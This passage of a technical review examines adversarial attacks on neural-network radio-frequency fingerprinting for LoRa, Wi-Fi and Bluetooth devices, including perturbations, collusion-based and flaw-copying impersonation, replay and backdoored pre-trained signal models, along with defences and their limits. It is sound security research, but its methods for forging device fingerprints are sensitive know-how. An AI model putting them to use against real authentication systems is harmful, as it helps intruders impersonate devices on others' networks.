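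An attacker does not seem to need a surrogate of the same type as the victim, but cannot easily predict which surrogate will work. The UCLA attacker could have found out by trying, but the black-box attacker in this study gets no feedback and so would not know whether a perturbation was working half the time or nearly always.

### Other devices, other days and a late start

A universal perturbation that misled the CNN on 83.8% of packets on the first day did about as well on recordings from five other dates, so such perturbations did not need frequent replacement.

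The attacker didn't need recordings of the victim's devices either. The researchers trained new victim networks on the second group of devices and attacked them with perturbations designed using the first group, and the attacks were only modestly less successful. However, the groups were partly similar, since half of the devices in the first were the same model as every device in the second.

An attacker also has to detect a packet before interfering with it, and so misses the beginning. To simulate this, the researchers left the start of each recorded packet untouched and added the perturbation after a short delay. The delayed perturbation worked less well than a complete one but better than one added without regard to timing. Extra power made up much of the difference between it and the complete perturbation.

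The final test combined all these handicaps. In one pairing, the attacker designed a perturbation using a GRU network and the first group of devices, then used it against a CNN trained on the second group. At −18 dB, the CNN misclassified 81.7% of packets (the paper's conclusion gives 80.5%). Noise of the same power caused errors in only about 0.4%.

### Why the low-knowledge result is not impersonation

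The 98.9% rate is for a chosen target, but the 81.7% rate is only for untargeted misclassification. The surrogate network was trained on the first group of devices and has no output for a device in the second group, so an attacker cannot use it to steer signals towards one. To impersonate a particular device, the attacker would need that device's signals in the surrogate's training data, which is the requirement that the final test removed.

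The low-knowledge attacker can still disrupt the network. If a system checks each packet's fingerprint against its claimed identity, most genuine packets would fail the check. Ordinary jamming can also stop genuine packets, but noise as weak as this perturbation barely affected the classifier. Albousayri and Hamdaoui accordingly classify the work as a misclassification attack, and they fault it, among other studies, for omitting the bit error rate. When they tried perturbations made for individual signals on Bluetooth devices, only an attacker with full access had much success, and that attack caused many bit errors.

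The other major limit applies to every result in the study, including the white-box ones. The researchers used direct injection, adding the perturbation to the finished spectrogram. Over the air, the attack signal would instead overlap with the genuine one before the receiver computed a spectrogram. Let $R$ be the genuine signal's strength at one frequency and moment, $V$ the attack signal's strength, and $\varphi$ the phase difference between them on arrival. The power that a spectrogram measures is

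$$R^2 + V^2 + 2RV\cos\varphi.$$

The last term can be positive or negative depending on $\varphi$, which changes with the attacker's position and with the drift between the two radios' oscillators. The same transmission could therefore brighten a point in the spectrogram one time and darken it another. The researchers added $v$ directly, which gave the attacker exact control over every point. The results show how sensitive the networks are to small changes in their input, but not how often an attacker could produce those changes by radio.

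### Training the classifier on attacks

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the defender generates attack signals and includes them in the training data. In its standard form, it looks for network parameters $\theta$ that keep the error low even under the worst perturbation $\delta$ of a permitted size:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta,\, y,\, \theta)\right],$$

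where $L$ measures how wrong the network's answer is.

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Image-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting* (Papangelo, Pistilli and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this defence. Its fingerprinting system plots 100,000 received samples on the I/Q plane, counts how many fall into each small square, and treats the counts as an image. It identified six software-defined radios perfectly when nobody attacked it.

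The attacker knew the model and trained a separate generative adversarial network to imitate each radio. For three of the six radios, the forged images reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than 32%. For the others, accuracy fell by no more than 18 percentage points. Papangelo and colleagues explain that the models of radios whose samples varied more over time tolerated larger errors, which made those radios easier to imitate.

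The researchers then added an "adversary" class and trained the system on some of the forged images. It rejected over 99% of the forgeries, while its accuracy on genuine devices fell slightly, to 98%. When trained against untargeted perturbations, the system resisted the weaker ones almost completely, but its accuracy against the strongest was about 81%, and only 52% for the least stable radio.

These experiments share a limit with the LoRa study. The researchers recorded the genuine signals over a cable but fed the forged images directly to the classifier. The training and test forgeries also came from the same generators, so the 99% rate shows that the system can recognise forgeries from generators used in its training. An attacker could train a new generator against the strengthened system.

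A LoRa experiment with just two legitimate devices raises a similar doubt. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, Sagduyu and Erpek (2024) reduced an untargeted attack's success from 98.7% to 0.29%. The trained network still misclassified about 4% of unperturbed signals, so it did better under attack than without one. It may have learned to recognise traces of the particular method that produced the attacks. Sagduyu and Erpek caution that the defence may not work against types of attack the network was not trained on.

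Yuan and Sahay (2025) later found a related effect in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*. They trained a classifier on perturbations from a simple one-step method, and its accuracy began to rise again as that attack grew stronger. They attribute this to overfitting, which makes performance unpredictable at other attack strengths.

Their own defence instead changes the classifier's input to a spectrogram. The roles in their study are reversed, because the transmitter adds the perturbation to stop an eavesdropper from fingerprinting it. The eavesdropper only has to tell trusted Wi-Fi devices from untrusted ones, which it did with 88% accuracy without perturbation. Strong perturbations cut the accuracy of an unprotected classifier to as little as 20%. The spectrogram classifier kept about 60% accuracy when its network had the same design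 as the one the transmitter had practised on, and about 80% when the design differed. In some conditions, it was up to 40 percentage points more accurate than one protected by adversarial training.

However, spectrograms did not protect the LoRa networks, probably because Ma and colleagues designed their perturbations on spectrograms, whereas Yuan and Sahay designed theirs for a classifier of raw samples. The defence may therefore work only if the attacker does not know which representation the system uses, and the black-box attacker in the LoRa study did know.

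None of these three studies trained a fingerprinting system against universal perturbations. The nearest evidence comes from modulation recognition, where a classifier identifies how a signal encodes its data. *Wireless Universal Adversarial Attack and Defense for Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2024) simulated a black-box universal attack that lowered accuracy by 19.3% when its power equalled that of the noise. Training on such perturbations raised accuracy by 11.2%, which undid only part of the damage.

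### Backdoors in pre-trained models

Ma and colleagues' attacker acts only once the classifier is in use. An attacker who can influence the model earlier needs to know even less about the victim. Training a large network is expensive, so operators may download one that someone else has trained on unlabelled signals and add a small classifier for their own devices. In *Unveiling the Threat*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if the downloaded model contains a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular pattern, called a trigger.

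In this threat model, the attacker takes a clean public model, retrains it to respond to several triggers, and republishes it as an improved version. The attacker never sees the victim's data, device names or training process. But the operator has to adopt the model, so the attack depends on the operator trusting its source.

Zhao and colleagues tested nine versions of such models on five sets of Wi-Fi and LoRa signals. Without a trigger, the altered models usually identified devices about as accurately as the clean ones, so an operator would have little reason to suspect them. With a trigger, classifiers for 130 Wi-Fi devices misidentified the device 90% to 99% of the time. For the sets with ten devices, the error rate was often around 90%, the same as random guessing.

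The backdoor also doesn't let an attacker impersonate a chosen device, because an attacker who doesn't know which devices the victim has enrolled can't decide in advance which name a trigger will produce. The researchers wanted each of their eight triggers to produce a different wrong name, and the eight together produced between two and eight names. The triggers were somewhat closer to a real radio attack than the LoRa perturbations, because the researchers added them to the raw samples and the triggers still worked after conversion to a spectrogram.

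Retraining part of the model on clean signals usually failed to remove the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues had more success with distillation, which uses a retrained copy of the model to train the suspect one. In one case, this cut the misidentification rate from 94% to 11%, but in more than half of the cases the rate stayed high, and in a third the model became less accurate on ordinary signals.

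## A helper who listens from elsewhere: the collusion study of 2025

The LoRa attacker practised on surrogates and never learned whether the practice was working. In *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, the attacker gets feedback from a partner, called the colluder, who runs a second receiver with the same feature extraction and classifier as the victim's, but in a different place. The colluder listens to both the attacker and the target device, and reports how their signals differ and which device the classifier identifies. The attacker adjusts its signal until the colluder's classifier identifies it as the target's, and then transmits to the victim.

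### What the attacker still doesn't know

The attacker does not need to know its own transmitter's flaws, because the colluder judges signals that have already passed through that hardware. The channel to the victim receiver remains unknown.

The study describes this setting as both white-box and partial knowledge. It is white-box because the attacker and colluder know everything about the classifier, and partial knowledge because they lack some information about the radios and channels.

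The study also compares its assumptions with those of seven earlier attacks. Three of them help to place it:

| Attack | Classifier knowledge | Attacker's own flaws considered | Channel effects considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich, 2010 | structure and parameters | no | none |
| UCLA, 2020 | neither | no | noise and echoes, with similar channels for attacker and legitimate devices |
| First collusion attack, 2022 | structure only | yes | noise and single-path fading |
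| Collusion study, 2025 | structure and parameters | yes | noise, echoes, movement and differing channels |

The comparison is useful but rough. Its ETH Zurich entry fits the attacker who imitated features, not the one who replayed recordings and knew nothing about the system. The comparison doesn't separate real channels from simulated ones, though both the ETH Zurich and UCLA teams transmitted real signals. It also doesn't list feedback, although the colluder's reports are far more informative than the UCLA attacker's single bit.

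The collusion study suggests that an attacker without the victim's classifier could train a surrogate on intercepted signals, but it does not test this. When Albousayri and Hamdaoui later ran the attack on Bluetooth signals, it worked very well with full access and failed without it.

### Why the first colluder's verdict was unreliable

The idea of a colluder comes from *Colluding RF Fingerprint Impersonation Attack Based on Generative Adversarial Network* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022). Their colluder compared the attacker's signal with the legitimate user's and sent back the difference. The attack succeeded in a simulation where the channel stayed constant for a block of signal and then changed.

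That attack assumes that a forgery the colluder can't distinguish from the real signal will also fool the victim. The collusion study disputes this assumption, which echoes undermine by altering a signal differently at each receiver. Shi and colleagues put the attacker's receiver right next to the victim's for this reason. The collusion study instead attacks a system whose features are supposed to look the same wherever the receiver is.

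### Turning the channel into a constant

Let $F(\omega)$ be the frequency content of a device's preamble after its hardware has altered it, and $H(\omega)$ the effect of the channel at frequency $\omega$. Without noise, the receiver measures the power

$$P(\omega) = |F(\omega)|^2\,|H(\omega)|^2.$$

A logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$\log P(\omega) = 2\log|F(\omega)| + 2\log|H(\omega)|.$$

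The system then subtracts the average over all frequencies. Writing that average as a bar, the result is

$$C(\omega) = 2\left(\log|F(\omega)| - \overline{\log|F|}\right) + 2\left(\log|H(\omega)| - \overline{\log|H|}\right).$$

This is the study's channel-resistant feature, the centralised logarithmic power spectrum. Every packet starts with the same preamble, so differences in the first bracket come from the hardware, not the message.

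The study's own formula contains only the first bracket. The study justifies dropping the channel by assuming that it stays constant during each preamble. But constancy over time doesn't make the second bracket zero, because the average is taken over frequency. That bracket is zero only if the channel is flat, meaning that it weakens every frequency equally. Echoes usually prevent this, because delayed copies of a signal reinforce each other at some frequencies and partly cancel at others.

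In an example with invented numbers, a device's flaws raise the power at one frequency by 1 decibel, lower it at a second by 1 decibel, and leave two others unchanged. A flat channel that weakens all four by 60 decibels gives readings of −59, −61, −60 and −60. Subtracting their average, −60, recovers the pattern +1, −1, 0, 0. If the channel instead weakens the four frequencies by 58, 62, 60 and 60 decibels, subtracting the average gives +3, −3, 0, 0, and two thirds of that pattern comes from the channel.

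### Other ways of removing the channel

Constancy over time is the right assumption for a different method. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Scalable and Channel-Robust Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification for LoRa*, divide the spectrum of one short segment of signal by that of the segment before it:

$$\frac{H(\omega)\,F_2(\omega)}{H(\omega)\,F_1(\omega)} = \frac{F_2(\omega)}{F_1(\omega)}.$$

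The channel cancels even if it varies with frequency, as long as it doesn't change between the segments, which start 128 microseconds apart. Shen and colleagues had good reason not to rely on a flat channel, because their recordings showed clear distortion from echoes, though engineers sometimes treat LoRa channels as flat. Ma and colleagues attacked a spectrogram of this kind in the LoRa study.

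Chen, Hu and Zhang (2025) point out in *Fighting Fire with Fire* that division also cancels any hardware flaw that acts on both segments like a fixed filter, so it removes part of the fingerprint along with the channel. They compared signals from two moments when the channel was different, and recognised three types of device with over 95% average accuracy at speeds up to 30 km/h. However, their calculation requires a nearly flat channel, and they excluded signals whose channel varied too much.

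A feature described as channel-resistant can therefore resist only certain channels. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) complain in *Silhouette Score Efficient Radio Frequency Fingerprint Feature Extraction* that researchers have mostly justified such features by experiment, with little theory to show when each should work.

### Why the colluder can stand somewhere else

If a feature is the same from every location, the colluder measures what the victim would measure. If the colluder also uses the same classifier, it must classify any signal as the victim would. The attacker therefore no longer needs to know the victim's channel or place a receiver beside the victim's.

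The formula for $C(\omega)$ also shows how this can go wrong. Let $c_S$ be the first bracket for the attacker's signal and $c_X$ the first bracket for the target's, both including the factor of 2. Let $h$ stand for the channel's remainder on each path, with $A$ for the attacker, $T$ for the target, $C$ for the colluder and $V$ for the victim. Suppose the forgery is perfect from where the colluder stands:

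$$c_S + h_{AC} = c_X + h_{TC}.$$

At the victim receiver, the difference between the forgery and the genuine signal is then

$$(c_S + h_{AV}) - (c_X + h_{TV}) = h_{TC} - h_{AC} + h_{AV} - h_{TV}.$$

Over flat channels, all four terms are zero, and the colluder's result also applies to the victim. Over other channels, the forgery has an error that depends on four paths, two of which end at a receiver the attacker can't observe. A classifier trained on varied channels will tolerate some of this error, because it has to accept genuine signals that vary in similar ways.

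### How the attacker learns

A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short summary with some randomness and then builds a new signal from that summary, generates the forged signals. Training rewards signals that keep a natural waveform, match the target's features and lead the classifier to identify them as the target's.

The 2025 study also tested a generative adversarial network, as in the 2022 attack. It failed, and the classifier consistently identified its forgeries as a different device. The target's features vary so little that the discriminator soon rejects every forgery with confidence, which leaves the generator with no information about which changes would help. The autoencoder avoids this problem because its training measures the distance to the target's features directly.

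### Ten simulated transmitters

All the results come from simulations in MATLAB. The ten legitimate transmitters and one attacker differed only in their I/Q imbalance. The simulations covered four types of channel: one with noise alone, two standard models of an office (A and B), and one of a moving vehicle. Each transmitter had an independent path.

According to the study, the attack "essentially maintains" a success rate above 95% under different channel conditions, compared with about 10% by chance. The authors trained the attack on each of four types of channel and tested it on all four. The forgeries adapted least well when the attack was trained with noise alone and best when it was trained on the vehicle channel. The authors acknowledge that success falls as the colluder's channel and the victim's become less alike, which should not happen if the feature removes the channel completely.

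On office channel A, the success rate also fell to around 80% for certain devices when the attack had been trained with noise alone or on office channel A itself. The paper mainly attributes this to mismatched channels, but that can't easily explain the drop after training on office channel A, since the training and test channels were of the same type. The paper also suggests that some devices had similar I/Q imbalance, so the classifier could confuse them, which fits this case better.

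The largest failures came when the simulation removed the steady direct path between transmitter and receiver:

| Test channel | Success without a direct path | Success with a strong direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Office A | 97.4% | nearly 100% |
| Office B | 0.2% | 100% |
| Vehicle | 12.4% | 99.8% |

The vehicle result without a direct path is close to chance. The office B result is far below chance, so the classifier must have identified almost every forgery as some other device.

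The study attributes these failures to severe fading and distortion. A more specific explanation is the part of the channel's effect that remains after the average is subtracted. Subtracting the average works when the channel is nearly flat, as it is when a strong direct path outweighs the echoes. Without such a path, the flattest of the three models is office A, where the echoes arrive closest together. The study doesn't test this explanation. It also reports only the attack's success rate for these conditions, so the system may have been failing to recognise genuine devices too. In that case, the forgeries' failure would be little evidence of security.

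### What the simulation leaves untested

Real transmitters also differ in carrier frequency, amplifier distortion and filtering, and the collusion study calls for a wider range of flaws. Including more flaws would give the classifier more to check, all of which the attacker would have to match. It would also make the attacker's own transmitter harder to correct, since an amplifier's distortion changes with the signal passing through it.

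The simulation also leaves out receiver hardware, on the grounds that a given receiver adds the same fingerprint to everything it receives. This is sound for a system with one receiver, but the attack uses two, the colluder's and the victim's. Each front end would add its own uneven response to the spectrum, and nothing in the feature removes it. The Auckland results suggest that this could matter, unless the victim's system is also receiver-independent.

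Learning may also be harder with real radios. In a simulation, a program can calculate how a small change to the signal would affect the classifier's output after the signal passes through the attacker's transmitter and the channel. A real attacker doesn't know exactly how the transmitter and channel alter the signal, and the colluder sees only the signals that arrive. The study doesn't explain how the attacker would work out which change to make, or how many practice transmissions this would take.

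The forged signal is a preamble, which carries no message. The study reports no bit error rate and doesn't show that the victim could decode a command sent after the preamble.

### Does resisting the channel make forgery easier?

In the study, the same kind of attack failed against a system that used raw samples instead of the channel-resistant feature, and the classifier named devices almost at random. The colluder's readings changed so much with the channel that they gave the attacker no reliable guidance.

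This supports the idea of a trade-off, but it does not justify returning to raw samples, because the same instability makes genuine devices hard to recognise. The transient-based system at ETH Zurich had the same weakness. It rejected replays from a new location, but it also failed to recognise its own devices when they moved. A channel-resistant system gives up that accidental protection to be usable.

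A fingerprint that works across locations loses one protection, the attacker's ignorance of the victim's channel. The attacker still has to produce the right features, and some may be harder to produce than others. This is probably why Albousayri and Hamdaoui found that the representation most accurate across locations was also the hardest to impersonate.

A defender could also bring the channel back as a separate check. Zhang and colleagues list "channel context" among the measures that make repeated forgery harder, along with tests that a message is fresh and challenges the sender must answer. The fingerprint would then identify the hardware, and the channel would show whether the signal had arrived by a plausible route. The check would have to be fairly loose for a device that moves.

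Another possible defence is to use a feature that is stable only at the intended receiver. In the method of Yang and colleagues, the device receives a signal from the authenticating receiver and transmits back its reciprocal at each frequency. The channel between them is the same in both directions, so it cancels on the way back. A colluder elsewhere would receive a signal affected by two different channels, which would not cancel. Yang and colleagues designed the method to improve recognition, and its value against a colluder is an inference. The method also requires extra work from the device, unlike ordinary fingerprinting.

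The collusion study of 2025 proposes something similar for future work. Legitimate devices would add a disturbance to their signals that only the intended receiver could remove, so a colluder could not observe the true fingerprint. Like Liu and Ning's defence of link signatures, this would require the device and the receiver to share a secret.

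## An attacker who knows almost nothing: the replay and imitation study of 2025

*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting*, which Cao, Adhikari and colleagues posted in July 2025 and revised that October, describes an attacker who has standard radio equipment, listens to the enrolled devices and knows what kind of frame they send. This attacker has neither the partner nor the copy of the victim's classifier that the attack in the collusion study requires. The attacker knows nothing about the classifier, so this is a black-box attack by NIST's definition.

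### Six radios in one laboratory

The researchers used six software-defined radios of the same model: four enrolled devices, one attacker and one access point. The radios were in an indoor laboratory, up to 18 metres apart, with no direct path between any transmitter and receiver. The attacker's radio was about two metres from the access point. All transmitters sent Wi-Fi frames, with random data in some recordings and the same data every time in others.

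Cao and colleagues used a convolutional network that took raw samples and always named one of the four devices. They trained it on one set of recordings and tested it on another made two hours later. With random data, the transmitters had also moved between the two sets. The network was 99.95% accurate in training, but it then identified device 4 as device 3 in 98.71% of cases.

With repeated frames, the network still recognised the devices well two hours later. The paper reports that the transmitters had moved in this test too, but its list of recordings shows the same location for both sessions.

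### The replay test left out the retransmission

For the replay attack, the attacker recorded the enrolled devices while the access point was collecting its training data. The researchers then ran these recordings through the network. They report that the attacker could impersonate devices 2, 3 and 4, each with a probability above 95%, and that the overall untargeted success rate was 95.96%.

However, the paper describes no retransmission of these recordings. In the earlier notation, $X$ is the target's signal, $H_{TA}$ is the channel from target to attacker, and $H_{AV}$ is the channel from attacker to victim. Let $R_A$ and $R_V$ be the effects of the two receivers and $D_A$ the distortion from the attacker's transmitter. Treating all of these as simple filters and ignoring noise, the network examined

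$$R_A\,H_{TA}\,X, \qquad \text{whereas a real replay would deliver} \qquad R_V\,H_{AV}\,D_A\,R_A\,H_{TA}\,X.$$

The test therefore omits the attacker's transmitter, the second channel and the access point's receiver, which are the usual reasons for expecting a replay to fail. The ETH Zurich team did replay signals over the air with a laboratory generator, but the 2025 test doesn't show whether signals replayed with ordinary equipment could fool a neural network.

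The 95.96% success rate is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define success. It can't mean being identified as any of the four enrolled devices, since a classifier that always names one of the four would give a rate of 100%.

### Sending the right kind of frame

In the other attack, which the study calls naive impersonation, the attacker sends frames in the expected format from its own radio without copying anyone's radio fingerprint. The frames carry that radio's flaws. The network in this test had learned from repeated frames.

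| Attacker's frames | Named device 1 | Named device 2 | Named device 3 | Named device 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same frame as in training | 1.86% | 0% | 0.09% | 98.06% |
| Random data | 13.8% | 0.49% | 48.03% | 37.68% |

Cao and colleagues attribute this to training on raw samples, which combine the effects of the hardware, the surroundings and the message. Nothing in the training forces the network to separate these effects. The access point stays in one place, so signals from anywhere in the room probably reach it along some of the same reflected paths. An unknown radio's hardware flaws match those of no enrolled device, but its surroundings and frame resemble those in the training data, so the network confidently identifies it as an enrolled device.

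The table supports the part of this explanation about the message, because changing the data cut the largest share from 98% to 48% even though the attacker's hardware was the same in both rows.

The evidence about the surroundings is weaker, because the researchers didn't move the access point or try another room. They measured the channels and found correlations well below 0.5 between the training recordings and the later ones. They use this to reject an earlier theory that networks confuse devices whose channels are similar. The low correlations also fit poorly with their own suggestion of shared paths, though a few paths could be shared even when the overall correlation is low.

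A simpler possibility is that the attacker's radio happened to resemble device 4. The two radios were the same model, and the researchers tried only one attacker. A single radio repeating a single frame also gives the network almost the same input every time, so we would expect consistent output whatever the cause. Tests with several attacking radios would help to distinguish these explanations.

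### The system's errors choose the target

The study calls the consistent errors a "backdoor", although nobody put it there deliberately. The attacker can't choose which device to pass as. With repeated frames, an attacker would nearly always have passed as device 4 and never as device 2. Sending random data changed the most common match from device 4 to device 3, but an attacker without access to the classifier couldn't have predicted that.

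This matters little if the network admits any enrolled device and gives them all the same rights. If the system also checks the fingerprint against a claimed identity, the attacker has to claim the right one. An attacker who picked one of the four names at random would succeed 25% of the time.

*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, the October 2026 study of ships' identity transmitters, measured how much an attacker gains by knowing which identity to claim. Its system compares each ship's signals with the enrolled fingerprint of the ship it claims to be. When unknown ships claimed random enrolled identities, the system detected 97.9% of the attempts. When each claimed the identity of the enrolled ship whose signals were most like its own, detection fell to 58%. The researchers found these matches using the system's own classifier and enrolment data, which the attacker in the 2025 study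 doesn't have.

### Why a confidence threshold stopped so little

A common way to make a closed-set classifier reject strangers is to refuse any signal about which the network seems unsure. The network gives each device $k$ a score $a_k$, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

Cao and colleagues rejected every signal whose highest probability was below 0.95. This stopped 5.13% of the attacker's repeated frames and 21.19% of its random ones. (These figures come from the paper's text, and its table swaps them. If both tests used the same signals, the text must be right, because the table's figures would mean that the threshold increased the number of random frames accepted as device 3.) About 94% of all repeated frames still passed as device 4.

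High confidence is weak evidence of identity because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the scores for four devices are 5, 0, 0 and 0, the highest probability is 98%. Scores of −5, −10, −10 and −10 also give 98%. A signal that matches every enrolled device badly can therefore pass the threshold if it matches one of them less badly than the rest.

Cao and colleagues conclude that checking the network's output can't correct what the network has learned, and that the signal needs better processing before it reaches the network. They suggest estimating flaws such as I/Q imbalance separately, but leave this for future work.

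### Rogue devices that claim an enrolled identity

An earlier study had already tried better processing, with good results against attackers who also transmitted with their own unaltered hardware. Yang, Camtepe and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Security Enhancement of Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification in Time-Varying Channels*, enrolled 20 LoRa devices and used five more of the same design as rogues. Each rogue claimed the identity of an enrolled device. The threat model assumes that the attacker knows the message formats and addresses and can silence the genuine device, but the rogues didn't imitate any device's fingerprint.

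The system has each device send one preamble at high power and the next at low power. The device's amplifier distorts the signal differently at the two levels, while the channel hardly changes in between. Dividing one spectrum by the other cancels the channel, as in the LoRa method of Shen and colleagues, and leaves the amplifier's response to the change in power. The system discards pairs of preambles that a moving antenna or passing object has distorted too much. The researchers first trained the system's network on recordings made in a chamber that absorbs reflections, then retrained it on 100 samples per device from the place where it would be used. For comparison, they trained a conventional network from scratch on ordinary spectrograms of the same samples.

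They measured security by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of genuine signals that the system accepts against the share of rogue signals that it accepts. The area under it has a simple meaning. If $s_g$ is the score of a randomly chosen genuine signal and $s_r$ that of a randomly chosen rogue signal, then

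$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(s_g > s_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_g = s_r).$$

A perfect system scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5.

| Place | Amplifier feature and retrained network | Spectrogram and conventional network |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors, through a wall | 0.992 | 0.939 |
| Outdoors, 104.5 metres, view blocked by buildings | 0.993 | 0.918 |

Indoors, a rogue signal would thus outscore a genuine one about 0.8% of the time with the new system and 6.1% with the conventional one. The two systems differ in both the feature and the training, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. But Yang and colleagues report that the feature helped on its own.

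### How both studies can be right

The 2025 network was tested in new conditions without retraining. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, recorded each device for an hour in each place and drew both the retraining samples and the test samples from those recordings. People were walking around, so the channel varied, but the network had already been trained on samples from the same place and hour. Even the conventional network had this advantage, which may partly explain why it did fairly well.

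*Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* (November 2026) tests a LoRa system without such retraining. The system also uses a channel-resistant feature, but it was trained on recordings made one metre from the receiver, with simulated channels and noise added. Against a rogue device of the same model as half of the enrolled devices, its AUC was 0.996 at the location with the strongest signal and 0.581 at the one with the weakest. The paper attributes the drop to noise.

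The two studies also ask different questions. Cao and colleagues ask whether an intruder passes as anyone, while Yang and colleagues ask whether it passes as the device it claims to be, and they pool the results for all 20 targets. Pooling can hide the error that the 2025 study found. Imagine a classifier that recognises every genuine device perfectly but always mistakes each rogue for one particular enrolled device, with full confidence. When the rogue claims any of the other 19 identities, it scores zero. When it claims the favoured one, it ties with the genuine device. The pooled AUC is then

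$$\tfrac{19}{20} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{20} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.975.$$

Even with a figure this high, every rogue has an identity under which it always gets in. The measured figure, 0.992, is higher. Under the same assumptions, it allows only one such match among the 100 pairings of rogue and target, so the amplifier feature and retraining do seem to have prevented most errors of this kind. Results for each pairing would confirm or refute this.

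Retraining on site also allows an attack that the 2025 threat model excludes. If a rogue device sends signals under an enrolled device's name during enrolment, the network learns the rogue's fingerprint as the genuine one. In the eight cases that Yang and colleagues show, this attack brought the AUC below 0.9. Their defence trains a second network from scratch and checks for unusual disagreement between the two. With 200 samples per device, it detected 93% of these attacks indoors and 91% outdoors, but with 50 samples it detected only 63% and 55%.

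### Better scores still need a threshold

Later results support the finding that confidence is a poor way to recognise strangers, but not that raw samples are always a mistake. In the ship study, the researchers used raw samples and tested the system at least ten days after enrolment. On single messages, softmax confidence gave an AUC of 0.843, and the distance to the nearest enrolled fingerprints gave 0.899. Combining the evidence from 50 messages raised this to 0.956. In a version trained on a few extra ships, replacing the raw samples with a spectrogram designed to cancel the channel lowered the AUC from 0.964 to 0.770. Moving ships may have given the network more varied channels to learn from than four radios in a laboratory could.

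A confidence-type score can even be higher for a rogue device than for genuine ones. In the November 2026 LoRa study, one rival method accepts a signal if the network's highest raw score is large enough. Against one rogue device, this method had an AUC of 0.152 at the location with the strongest signal, so the rogue usually outscored the genuine devices.

A system with a high AUC also needs a well-chosen threshold. *From Identification to Discovery* (2026) tested LoRa systems on 500 samples from unknown devices and 1,000 genuine samples. Its own method rejected 490 of the unknown samples and accepted 959 of the genuine ones. Two rival methods, at the thresholds set for them, rejected no genuine samples but rejected only 145 and 207 of the unknown ones.

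Even a well-chosen threshold can go out of date. In the ship study, a threshold set for 5% false alarms at enrolment produced 20.9% ten or more days later. Resetting it with several hours of new traffic from enrolled ships lowered false alarms to 5.3%, and the system then detected 88.8% of unknown ships. But the system selects that traffic by the identity each sender claims, so an impostor transmitting in those hours would make the new threshold more lenient.

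## An attacker with no access to the receiver or the classifier: the Bluetooth study of 2026

The attacker in *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* could not choose which device to impersonate, because the attack signals carried the flaws of the attacker's own radio. In July 2026, Albousayri and Hamdaoui of Oregon State University described an attacker who knows just as little about the classifier but copies the flaws of a chosen target's radio. They worked with Bluetooth Low Energy, the low-power form of Bluetooth used in watches, sensors and key finders, and tested the forged signals both over the air and by direct injection.

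### Three levels of access

Because the usual box labels cover only the classifier, Albousayri and Hamdaoui define three levels of access that take in the victim receiver as well:

| Access level | Victim receiver | Victim's classifier | What the attacker can practise on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | yes | yes | the victim's classifier itself |
| Limited | yes | no | a surrogate trained on the victim receiver's recordings |
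| None | no | no | a surrogate trained on another receiver's recordings |

Under NIST's definitions, an attacker with limited access and one with no access could both count as black-box attackers, since neither knows the classifier. They differ in whose receiver records the signals used to train the surrogate, and the Auckland results suggest that this can matter a lot.

The scheme classifies attackers by whether they have access to the receiver and to the classifier, but it names only three of the four possible combinations. It omits the attacker who has the classifier but not the victim receiver, such as the colluder in *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, who runs a copy of the classifier on a receiver somewhere else. The levels also leave out feedback and physical access to the target device, so an attacker with "no access" may still have either.

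### Copying the flaws behind the features

Albousayri and Hamdaoui's attacker copies the hardware flaws that cause the features. The attacker therefore does not need to know which features the system uses, unlike the ETH Zurich attacker, who imitated the features themselves.

A neural network uses recordings of the target's signal to estimate its flaws as eight numbers, including the carrier frequency offset and the I/Q imbalance. A signal generator then applies the same flaws to a new message. The simpler variant stops there and needs no surrogate classifier. The refined variant also adjusts the forged signal to suit a surrogate classifier, within a limit that keeps the adjustment from adding bit errors.

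The estimation method began as a way to recognise devices. Albousayri, Hamdaoui and Wong, in *Neural Network-Driven Estimation of Hardware Impairments for Robust Wireless Device Identification*, reported that the estimated flaws settle into a stable pattern once a device has warmed up. This stability makes the flaws useful for identification but also gives a forger a fixed pattern to copy.

Eight numbers can capture much of a Bluetooth device's fingerprint because the signal is simple. A transmitter sends a 1 by shifting its frequency up and a 0 by shifting it down, while the signal's strength stays the same. Amplifier distortion depends on strength, so it leaves little trace, and it is not among the eight flaws. A Wi-Fi signal's strength varies constantly, which would give a forger more to reproduce. The earlier work estimated flaws in Wi-Fi devices, but only to identify the devices.

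### Success at each level

The genuine devices were 31 development boards of a single model. For the main test, the researchers trained seven versions of a victim classifier and seven surrogates. They fed the forged signals directly into the victim classifiers and averaged the results over all 49 pairings. Each system examined raw samples and had 12 enrolled devices, so chance would give a success rate of 8.3%.

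The 2026 Bluetooth study also retested two older kinds of attack, the collusion attack of 2025 and one that adds a perturbation to a clean signal.

| Attack | Full access | Limited access | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied flaws, either variant | over 97% | over 97% | over 97% |
| Small perturbation | slightly above chance | slightly above chance | slightly above chance |
| Larger perturbation | about 63% | much lower | much lower |
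| Collusion attack | very successful | failed | failed |

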